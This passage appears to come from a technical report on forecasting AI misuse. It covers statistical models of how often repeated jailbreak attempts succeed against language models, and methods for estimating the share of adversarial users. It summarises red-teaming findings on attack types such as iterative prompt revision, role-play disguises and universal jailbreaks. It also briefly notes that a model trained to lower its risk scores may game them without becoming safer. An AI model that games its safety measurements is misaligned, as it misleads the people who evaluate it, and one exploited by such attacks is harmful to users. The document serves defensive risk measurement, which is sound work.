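In the invented example, the developer's test found a success rate of 0.1% per attempt. Adversarial users rarely stop after one attempt, so the forecast must use the chance that someone succeeds at least once in K attempts. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^K. On real models, some requests are far harder than others, so this formula can overstate a persistent attacker's chance of success several times over.

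### If every attempt has the same chance

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and therefore fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, the chance that all K of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself K times. The only alternative is at least one success, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% for 50 attempts, which is why about 49 of the 1,000 adversarial accounts succeeded. For 5,000 attempts, it is 99.3%. Every further 693 attempts halve the chance that an account still has no success.

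The 50 attempts per account are an average, and using an average in this formula can give the wrong answer. Suppose that 990 of the accounts make 10 attempts each and the other ten make 4,010 each. The total is still 50,000 attempts and the expected number of harmful responses is still 50, but only about 20 accounts succeed instead of 49. The ten persistent accounts get about 40 of the 50 responses. To forecast the number of successful attackers, a developer therefore needs to know how attempts are spread across accounts. It can get this from its usage logs, at least for the adversarial accounts it has found, but not from tests.

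### If some requests are harder than others

The chance of success varies widely between requests, even on recent commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that 45.6% of attempts to get Claude Fable 5.1 to help with psychological manipulation succeeded, while no attempt to get its help with developing exploits did.

Statisticians often describe this kind of variation with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The parameters α and β set its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is well below 1 and β is large, most of the probabilities are close to zero and a few are much higher. For example, Beta(0.1, 99.9) has a mean of 0.1%, but half of its probabilities are below about six in a million, and the highest 5% account for about 60% of the expected successes.

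Suppose that each adversarial account wants one particular thing and keeps asking for it, and that the chances of success for these requests follow a Beta distribution. Averaging the chance of K failures over the distribution gives

chance of at least one success = 1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + K) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + K)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table compares the result with the simple formula. All three columns have a mean success rate of 0.1% per attempt.

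| Attempts per account | Same chance for all | Beta(0.1, 99.9) | Beta(0.01, 9.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 16.4% | 3.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 32.5% | 6.1% |

The table includes the last column because the developer's invented test suggests even more variation than Beta(0.1, 99.9). After 50 attempts at each of 400 requests, only seven requests, or about 1.8%, had produced a confirmed success. Beta(0.01, 9.99) matches that percentage, though seven successful requests are too few to determine the distribution's shape with any confidence.

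If accounts keep going after they succeed, the expected number of harmful responses is the same in every column, but the number of accounts that receive them differs. For accounts that make 50 attempts, choosing the wrong column changes the estimated number of successful accounts by less than a factor of three, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the adversarial share. For accounts that make 5,000 attempts, the factor is 16.

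Which column applies also depends on what the attackers want. If someone tries a different request every time, each attempt has a new chance of success, averaging 0.1%, and the simple formula is right again. A fraudster who would accept any of a hundred scams is closer to the first column, while someone who needs the answer to one specific question is closer to the others.

This variation also explains a pattern that puzzled researchers. Two earlier studies, one on mathematics problems and one on jailbreaks, had found that the average failure rate after K attempts falls roughly as a power law, K^(−b) for some constant b, which is much slower than an exponential decline. Yet on any single request, independent attempts should make the chance of failure fall exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the data from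 both studies, including 159 harmful requests to several commercial models, and found that failure fell exponentially on each request but as a power law on average.

The two patterns are compatible because the easy requests succeed early. After ten attempts, most of the remaining requests have a success chance well below 10% per attempt, and after 1,000 attempts, well below 0.1%. The average slows down even though no request has become harder. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. The reverse also holds under mild conditions.

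A Beta distribution meets the condition with b = α. With Beta(0.1, 99.9), it would take about 100,000 attempts per account for half of the accounts to succeed, compared with 693 if every request had the same chance of success.

Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreak data. Its average failure rate fell faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of requests with very low success rates to slow the decline.

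The long-run forecast therefore depends on the requests with the lowest chances of success, which are the hardest to measure. In the developer's test, 393 of the 400 requests never had a confirmed success. A request with a 1% chance would fail all 50 attempts about 60% of the time, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance would almost always do so, so the two would often produce the same test result.

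### Predicting many attempts from a small test

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fill this gap by assuming that the chances follow a Beta distribution. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

1. Try each request n times and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely. The model is called Beta-binomial because each request's chance comes from a Beta distribution and, given that chance, its number of successes follows a binomial distribution.
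3. Use α and β to calculate ASR@N for an N much larger than n.

For large N, the exact formula above simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

A small α therefore means that the success rate grows slowly once N is large. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) The researchers usually got better predictions from a version anchored to the success rate that they had already measured:

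ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

For instance, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the predicted rate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.5, or about 87%. The anchored version doesn't need β, and it corrects for some of the difference between the real distribution and a Beta.

Feng and colleagues tested it on the same kind of data, 159 harmful requests from a public set called HarmBench. They tested all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66.) The baseline projects each request's observed success rate forward, so it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance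 of ever succeeding, whereas SABER gives it a chance that is low but not zero. SABER's worst prediction was 82.5%, against a true rate of 88.6%.

The tests also show why ASR@1 is a poor guide to how often persistent attackers succeed. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower success rate on a single attempt than one that adds machine-generated text to the request, but a higher one by 15 attempts.

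These results are good, but the setting was easier than the invented service. The researchers extrapolated to only ten times as many attempts as they had made, and the true success rates at 1,000 attempts were all above 72%. When successes are rare, the simplified formulas can be very inaccurate. With Beta(0.1, 99.9), the large-N formula gives a success rate of minus 7% at 50 attempts, because it is valid only when N is much larger than β. The anchored formula, starting from 4.0% at 50 attempts, gives 39.4% at 5,000 instead of the correct 32.5%.

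Feng and colleagues provide a correction that adds β + (α − 1)/2 to the number of attempts wherever it appears, which brings the answer back to 32.5%. They rarely needed the correction, because β was usually below 2 in their tests. A forecaster working with a well-defended model should use the correction or the exact formula from the start.

More requests would also make the estimate more accurate. When the researchers cut the number of requests from 159 to 40, the mean error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. The choice of judge matters at least as much, because a judge's false positives accumulate with every attempt. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests, a check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, while a rubric gave 50%.

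### Forecasting the worst of many queries

SABER predicts what happens when people repeat a fixed set of requests. A deployed model also receives a growing number of different queries, some of which will be more effective than any in the test. Jones and colleagues developed a method that forecasts how effective the best of these queries will be.

The method starts from the elicitation probability of each test query, which is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000 and answers it once, the query's elicitation probability is about 0.01%. Most tests record such a query as a refusal and discard the rest of the information. The elicitation probabilities show how close the model came to failing, even in a test with no failures.

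The forecaster then ranks the queries by elicitation probability and looks at the extreme quantiles, the levels that only a small fraction of queries exceed. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. The forecaster wants to estimate the level that one query in 100,000 reaches, but a test of 1,000 will probably not contain such a query.

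To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line, as is the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, so the researchers call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They fit a and b to the ten highest test scores and extend the line to rarer queries.

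If the elicitation probability is written as 10^(−x), a straight line in the double-logarithm score means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides x by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million (x = 6) and the highest is one in 10,000 (x = 4), so the factor is 1.5. The forecast for the highest probability is then about one in 460 among 10,000 queries (x = 2.7) and about one in 60 among 100,000 (x = 1.8), even if the model never failed in the test.

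Jones and colleagues use the forecast quantiles to calculate three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful response if the model answers every query once. For M queries it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M), which is the formula for repeated attempts with a different p for each one.

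Aggregate risk is useful when a single success would be a disaster. It is little use for the invented service, where the expected number of harmful responses is 50 a month. The aggregate risk there is already practically 100%, so doubling the number of adversarial users would barely change it. For frequent harms, the sum of the elicitation probabilities is more informative because it gives the expected number of incidents.

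To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the results for much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which uses the average and spread of all the scores rather than only the highest ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

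| Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method was better throughout, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Nearly three quarters of its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the rest must have been very far off. Its errors tended to be on the safe side, as it underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

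In most of these experiments the unwanted behaviour was one particular sentence or keyword, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that attackers don't adapt to the model and that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts can be too low even when both assumptions hold. They took real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset, and measured the chance that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. They drew the test and deployment prompts from the same pool, yet the method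 underestimated the highest probability among the deployment prompts for all eleven open-weight models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several causes. With only ten points, random noise affects the slope of the line, which on average makes the forecast too high. The true pattern may be a curve instead of a line, which can push the forecast either way. The test may also miss a rare but dangerous kind of query, which makes the forecast too low. Whether forecasts are too high or too low on average can depend on the size of the test. For one of the models, forecasts of a similar measure were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

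The most worrying cause of error in a misuse forecast is a kind of query missing from the test. Suppose one adversarial attempt in 1,000 uses a universal jailbreak that always works. A test of 400 requests drawn from real attempts would miss it about two thirds of the time. The 50,000 attempts in a month would include about 50 uses of the jailbreak, doubling the number of harmful responses. Extrapolating from the other requests could not predict this increase, however well the line fitted, because they give no sign that the jailbreak exists.

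Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that a small test predicts its worst failures more accurately. In two artificial settings, the fine-tuning cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. They trained only small models, and only on kinds of failure they already knew about. They also warn that a model trained to lower its risk scores may learn to do so without becoming safer. A developer could use the approach to make its forecasts more reliable, but would still have to find the universal jailbreak first.

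### Measuring very small probabilities

If a query draws a harmful response once in 10,000 times, a tester would need tens of thousands of responses to estimate this elicitation probability by counting, and would have to repeat the process for every query. Calculating the probability of one particular sentence takes much less computation, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful information.

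Angell and colleagues offer a better shortcut in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They make a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activity, so that harmful responses become common, and sample from that version instead. They then weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, estimates the original model's chance of a harmful response as the average, over all the samples, of

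(probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Suppose 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful response then counts as a thousandth of a success, so the estimate is 0.05 successes in 500, or one in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 responses from the original model would see no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

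Choosing the unsafe version is difficult. Harmful responses stay rare if it is too similar to the original, but if it is too different, it mostly produces responses the original would almost never give, and the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted samples. Angell and colleagues search automatically for a good compromise. On five small open-weight models, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

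Because the estimates took little compute, the researchers could measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had a chance of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording, so a tester who measured only the original wording would have called the request safe.

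The researchers then used 30% of these 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest probability among the rest, with good results. This was a fairly easy test because the random split could put versions of the same request in both groups, and because the larger group was only about twice the size of the smaller one.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model but outside testers usually can't. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before they answer. To apply it to a commercial service, the developer would also have to include the classifiers, for example by counting a response as harmful only if the classifiers would have let it through.

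### Are the attempts independent?

All the formulas for repeated attempts assume that, once a request's chance of success is fixed, each attempt is independent of the others, but the effect of wording casts doubt on this. Suppose one wording in 100 works 10% of the time and the others never work, so the average success rate is 0.1%. Someone who tries 50 different wordings has a 4.9% chance of at least one success, while someone who sends the same wording 50 times has only a 1.0% chance, because that wording is probably one that never works. Testers should therefore record whether their attempts were new wordings or repeats.

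In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) uses this distinction to model repeated jailbreak attempts, with separate terms for new versions of a request and for repeated responses to the same version. Based on the model, Biroli also disputes the power law, which requires a constant exponent. In one set of measurements, the exponent was about 0.1 after two attempts and passed 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. If the exponent keeps rising, a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts will predict too few later successes, and a safety forecast based on it will understate the risk.

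Biroli's explanation is that the chances of success follow something closer to a log-normal distribution, which has fewer requests that almost never succeed than a Beta does. To test this, Biroli fitted both distributions to results from two open-weight models, using 100 new versions of each request and 300 responses to each version. Biroli then predicted the share of requests that would still not have succeeded after up to 10,000 versions with one response each. The new distribution's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta distribution. On one of the models, the Beta was as accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the choice of distribution matters mainly for long extrapolations.

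Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential, which would mean that very persistent attackers succeed much sooner than expected. Biroli attributes this to the small number of requests in the tests. Once all but the hardest request have succeeded, the average failure rate depends on that request alone, and the chance of failure on any one request falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A larger set would contain harder requests and delay the change. Real attackers ask for far more things than the 400 in Biroli's tests, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the switch to an exponential will appear in deployment.

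This evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and from attacks that make random changes to a request. Biroli's model does not cover attackers who read each refusal and revise their next attempt in response. The study of Claude models by Franco does include such attacks, and in them most successes came early. The attack that tries and revises many prompts works in up to three steps, and the first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. (These totals differ from the study's confirmed counts of 393 and 685, so the proportions are approximate.)

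If the steps had been independent and every request had had the same chance of success, the totals would have been higher. The first step succeeded on 3.2% of the 7,826 requests to Fable 5. If each later step had succeeded on 3.2% of the remaining requests, three steps would have produced about 718 successes, about 50% more than the actual total. For Fable 5.1, the same calculation gives about 1,042 successes, compared with an actual total of 670. A forecaster who measured one step and applied the simple formula would have overestimated both totals.

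The reason for the early successes is less clear. The requests may differ in difficulty, with the easy ones succeeding right away, as in the Beta model, or the later prompts may be revisions of failed ones and share their faults. The results fit either explanation, and both may be true.

Franco concludes that additional steps gain the attacker little. That is fair for the second and third steps, but the tests stopped there, and small gains can add up over hundreds of attempts. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, the success rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 76% after 200 attempts to 89% after 1,000. These percentages don't transfer to the Claude models, because GPT-4.1-mini is much weaker and the attack is different. They are still a reason not to treat three steps as the limit of what a persistent attacker can achieve.

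Fable 5's apparent strength may also depend on how many attempts an attacker makes. Across the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models, Fable 5 returned an empty response to nearly 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, the three-step attack succeeded about equally often on both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Repeated attempts would reduce Fable 5's advantage if its empty responses are partly random, but not if it always returns nothing for the same requests. Franco did not test this, but a developer could by sending each blocked request many times.

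Different kinds of attempts are not interchangeable either. Franco also tried six fixed disguises on each request, such as codes and role-play templates, making 46,956 attempts against Fable 5. These produced 17 confirmed successes, while 7,826 runs of the three-step attack produced 393. Pooling the two kinds would give a success rate of about 0.7%, which is far too high for users who copy old templates and far too low for those who revise their prompts. K in the formula should count only attempts of the kind used to measure p, and a service with both kinds of user needs a separate calculation for each.

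## Estimating what share of users is adversarial

A developer can measure success rates by attacking its own model, but it can only learn how many of its users are adversarial by looking for them among all its users. Running a detector over every account and counting the flags can greatly overestimate the number when adversarial users are rare, because the detector also flags some ordinary accounts. In the invented example, where 1,000 of 100 million accounts are adversarial, even a good detector would give a count about 100 times too high.

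### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 adversarial accounts and about 100,000 of the benign ones. It classifies 99.9% of all accounts correctly, yet fewer than 1% of its flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × ε / [sensitivity × ε + false positive rate × (1 − ε)]

When the base rate ε is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase that share only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would increase it to 8.3%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

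*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this arithmetic to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. In its example, a small network writes a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect 20 of them. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real if the system detects every intrusion, and 58% if it detects 70% of them. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, but false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do at any similarly low base rate.

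In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson drew on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. The studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. The invented detector is wrong in 111 of every 112 flags. At ten minutes per flag, checking each month's flags would take about 105 full-time reviewers.

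One response is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that when few users are hackers, a user flagged by a good system may still be more likely innocent than guilty, and proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. If the developer in the example waited for a second flag and the detector's errors were independent, 810 adversarial accounts and about 100 benign ones would remain. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a penetration tester whose work looks suspicious in March will probably do similar work in April.

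The false positive rate also has to use the same unit as ε. If each benign account sent 100 requests a month and errors were independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of benign requests would flag 9.5% of benign accounts at least once a month, or 9.5 million out of 100 million. A classifier with a low false positive rate per request can therefore still be useless for counting adversarial users.

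### Card fraud as a comparison

Payment companies also have to find a few criminals in an enormous amount of ordinary traffic, but they have better data because victims notice missing money and complain. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or about one in 6,500. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* gives a ratio of fraud to turnover for the United Kingdom, apparently as a percentage. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, is a study of more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders.

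| Payments | Fraudulent share |
|---|---|
| European cards in 2024, by number | 0.015% |
| European cards in 2024, by value | 0.033% |
| Remote payments only, by number | 0.068% |
| In-person payments only, by number | 0.003% |
| UK cards in 2025, by value | 0.057% |
| Online payments studied by researchers, 2013 to 2015, by number | about 0.2% |

By number of payments, the rates range from 0.003% to 0.2%, a factor of more than 60, depending mostly on whether they were made remotely. The adversarial share of an AI service's users could vary just as much between its chat app, its coding agent and the interface it sells to other companies. A single ε for the whole service would hide these differences, and it would change whenever one product grew faster than the others.

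The rates are a poor guide to ε because they are shares of payments, and ε is a share of accounts. In the example, adversarial users send 50,000 of the service's 10 billion monthly requests, or 0.0005%, which is about one-thirtieth of the European rate by number. The example is invented, so this gap is not evidence about real AI services.

Fraud statistics also count successful fraud, while ε includes everyone who tries. UK card companies lost £595 million to fraud in 2025 and stopped another £1.33 billion, so the value of attempted fraud was more than three times the losses. An AI developer that counted only the users who got harmful answers would underestimate its adversarial share in the same way.

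Harm can fall while the share of fraudulent activity rises. Between 2018 and 2025, UK card fraud cases rose by 44% while losses fell by 11%, because criminals took smaller sums from more cards. (UK Finance counts defrauded cards, so a customer who loses money on two cards appears twice.) The forecast therefore needs separate, regularly updated estimates of ε and of harm per success.

### Correcting the count for false positives

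If the developer knows its detector's error rates, it can calculate the adversarial share from the share of accounts flagged:

ε = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This is the formula for a judge's measured success rate, solved for the true rate. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. In the example, the detector flags 0.100899% of accounts. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.1% leaves 0.000899%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true share, 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

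The calculation works because the error rates are exact. With slightly different assumptions, the same flags give very different answers.

| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated adversarial accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (correct) | 90% (correct) | 1,000 |
| 0.09% | 90% | 12,100 |
| 0.11% | 90% | −10,100 |
| 0.10% | 60% | 1,500 |

Misjudging the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points shifts the estimate by about eleven times the true value, while a much larger error in the sensitivity raises it by only 50%. The false positive rate matters more because nearly all the flags are false positives, and the estimate comes from the small remainder after subtracting them.

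*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a negative result means the observed rate could not have arisen from the assumed error rates, whatever the true prevalence. A developer would therefore know that something was wrong if it got −10,100, but would have no such warning if it got 12,100.

Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough is impractical. To estimate ε to within 50% at 95% confidence, the developer would have to run the detector on about 190 million accounts it knew were benign, nearly twice as many as the service has. Even if it knew the rate exactly, the number of false positives would vary by chance from month to month, so estimates of the number of adversarial accounts, which is actually 1,000, would mostly fall between about 300 and 1,700.

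In medicine, the problem is serious even at much higher base rates. Edwards and colleagues use a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The false positive rate came from a separate study in which one of only 32 people without HIV had tested positive. After correction, the estimated prevalence fell to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true prevalence could have been close to zero or several times the estimate.

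Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, caused a public argument over the same issue. Of the 3,330 people tested, 50 (1.5%) were positive. The test had also given positive results for two of 401 samples (0.5%) known to be negative. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, noted that a false positive rate of 1.5% would explain all 50 positives even if nobody had been infected, and that two errors in 401 samples could not rule out that rate.

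Toulis then considered every combination of prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate and kept those that fitted the counts reasonably well. These put prevalence anywhere from 0% to 2%, or between 0.7% and 1.5% if the false positive rate was close to 0.5%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) used a different method and estimated 1.89%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 3.51%. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the survey team revised its estimate to 1.2%, or 2.8% after adjusting for the county's demographics.

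The false positive rate was probably lower than the prevalence in Santa Clara, but in the example it is 100 times higher than ε, so the correction is far less likely to give a usable answer.

The error rates also have to apply to the population being studied. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable error rates may be the biggest obstacle to using the correction. An AI developer might measure false positives on its employees' accounts because it trusts them. But employees may write fewer violent novels or run more security tests than the public does, and a small difference in either would ruin the estimate.

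A developer can put an upper limit on the false positive rate without any accounts known to be benign. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* uses the fact that if a test does better than chance, its false positive rate can't exceed the share of people who test positive. The study looked for the Slovak county with the lowest such limit, after allowing for random variation. A developer could do the same across regions or types of customer if the false positive rate is similar in all of them. In the example, the flag rate for the whole service means the false positive rate is at most 0.1009%. The true rate could be anything up to that limit, so there could be between zero and about 112,000 adversarial accounts.

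### Auditing a sample of accounts

A better approach is to have people read some of the accounts. Reading a simple random sample would be a waste of time, because 10,000 accounts would contain 0.1 adversarial ones on average and about 90% of such samples would contain none. In a stratified audit, reviewers divide the accounts into groups, or strata, by detector score and read a much larger fraction of the high-scoring ones. They then weight each result by the number of accounts it represents:

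estimated adversarial accounts = sum over strata of (accounts in stratum × share of reviewed accounts found adversarial)

The table shows how an audit of 10,000 accounts might turn out.

| Stratum | Accounts | Reviewed | Found adversarial | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 2,000 | 140 | 700 |
| Other flagged accounts | 90,899 | 5,000 | 11 | 200 |
| Unflagged accounts | 99,899,101 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

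Reviewers found that 151 of the 10,000 accounts they reviewed were adversarial. The weights are essential because applying that 1.5% directly to the whole service would give 1.5 million adversarial accounts, whereas the weighted estimate is 900, all of them flagged. The margin of error for the flagged accounts is about ±150 at 95% confidence, much smaller than the correction formula could achieve, because reviewers removed the false positives directly.

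The audit is much less informative about unflagged accounts. The detector missed 100 adversarial accounts, or one in every million unflagged accounts, so 3,000 reviews had almost no chance of finding any. Each unflagged account reviewed represents about 33,300 accounts, so finding one adversarial account among them would have raised the estimate from 900 to 34,200.

A reviewer's mistake would have the same effect. If reviewers wrongly judge one benign account in 10,000 to be adversarial, there is a 26% chance of at least one such mistake among the 3,000 unflagged accounts they review. Two people should therefore read any unflagged account that seems adversarial, without knowing its score, which might influence them.

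If reviewers can't eliminate their errors, the developer can combine survey weights with the correction formula. *From case counts to probability sampling* does this in a simulated epidemic, comparing estimates from ordinary case counts with estimates from random samples over 52 weeks. But the simulation assumes unlimited resources, while a developer's review team also has other work.

### Labels that arrive late or never

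Most developers already have a set of accounts that their investigators reviewed because the accounts looked dangerous. Fraud researchers have found several problems with this kind of data, which developers might otherwise use instead of paying for an audit.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how a real card fraud system produces its labels. Automatic rules block clearly fraudulent payments, and a classifier scores the rest. Investigators then phone the holders of the few cards with the riskiest payments and label the recent payments on those cards as genuine or fraudulent. Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a charge. After a period such as a month, the company treats every undisputed payment as genuine.

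The investigators label payments quickly, but they check only payments that already looked suspicious, so the share of fraud among those payments is not the share among all payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of a day when investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the 50 that criminals have used. The investigators know at once that 40% of the cards they checked were fraudulent, but they can't know that they found 80% of the fraudulent cards until disputes reveal the other ten.

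The researchers also tried a standard remedy for biased samples, giving more weight to the labelled cases that most resemble ordinary ones, but it didn't help when they trained a classifier on the investigators' labels. Reweighting works in a stratified audit because every account has a known chance of selection. When investigators read only the riskiest cases, low-scoring ones have no chance of selection, so reweighting can't correct for their absence.

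A random audit would fix this, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each check would take time from a high-risk case. A developer that wants to estimate ε would therefore do better to give the audit its own staff and budget.

AI developers have a further problem, because they have no equivalent of the cardholder who reports fraud. The victim of a phishing email or malware rarely knows that a model helped to write it, let alone which account was used. If a developer treats accounts as benign when nobody complains, the 100 missed accounts in the example will stay labelled as benign. The detector will have flagged all 900 of the known adversarial accounts, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Its sensitivity would also appear to be 100% if it had caught only 300 of the 1,000 adversarial accounts.

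To measure the detector's sensitivity, the developer needs adversarial accounts that it found without the detector, such as through tips from police or other companies. It can also hire people to pose as attackers and see what share of them the detector flags. This estimate will be too high if real attackers hide better than the hired ones do.

Delays in labeling accounts also distort trends. Suppose investigators eventually find 900 adversarial accounts for each month, half of them in the month the misuse occurs and the rest over the following year. The latest month will show only 450, so a chart of monthly totals will appear to show a recent fall in misuse. The developer can correct for this by dividing 450 by one half, the fraction usually found by that point, as long as its investigators work at a steady pace.

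Delays can be much longer for investment and romance scams, whose victims sometimes take years to realise what has happened. UK Finance records a scam when someone confirms it, so many of the cases in its 2025 figures probably began in earlier years. The EBA and ECB revise their data so often that they warn against comparing figures from different editions. A developer should date each estimate of ε and expect the figures for recent months to rise.

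### Estimating how many nobody found

The audit found no adversarial users among 3,000 unflagged accounts. To see how many there could still be, suppose a fraction ε of the accounts in a group is adversarial and reviewers never make mistakes. The chance that n randomly chosen accounts include no adversarial ones is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives approximately

upper limit on ε at 95% confidence = 3 / n

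If an audit of 3,000 unflagged accounts finds no adversarial ones, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on their share. That could still mean nearly 100,000 adversarial accounts among all the unflagged ones, so the audit barely restricts the number that the detector missed.

To show that the share in the whole service is at most one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 random accounts and find no adversarial ones. At ten minutes each, this would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of work for one person. Even then, they would have only an upper limit, and the true share could be zero. In the example, where the true share is one in 100,000, a sample of this size would contain three adversarial accounts on average and would contain none only about 5% of the time. Finding just one would raise the upper limit to about one in 63,000.

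The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every adversarial account they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles, and the developer needs 600,000 reviews for the same result. Some adversarial accounts probably can't be recognised from their content, such as those of attackers who ask only harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers elsewhere, and no number of reviews can set a limit on how many of these there are.

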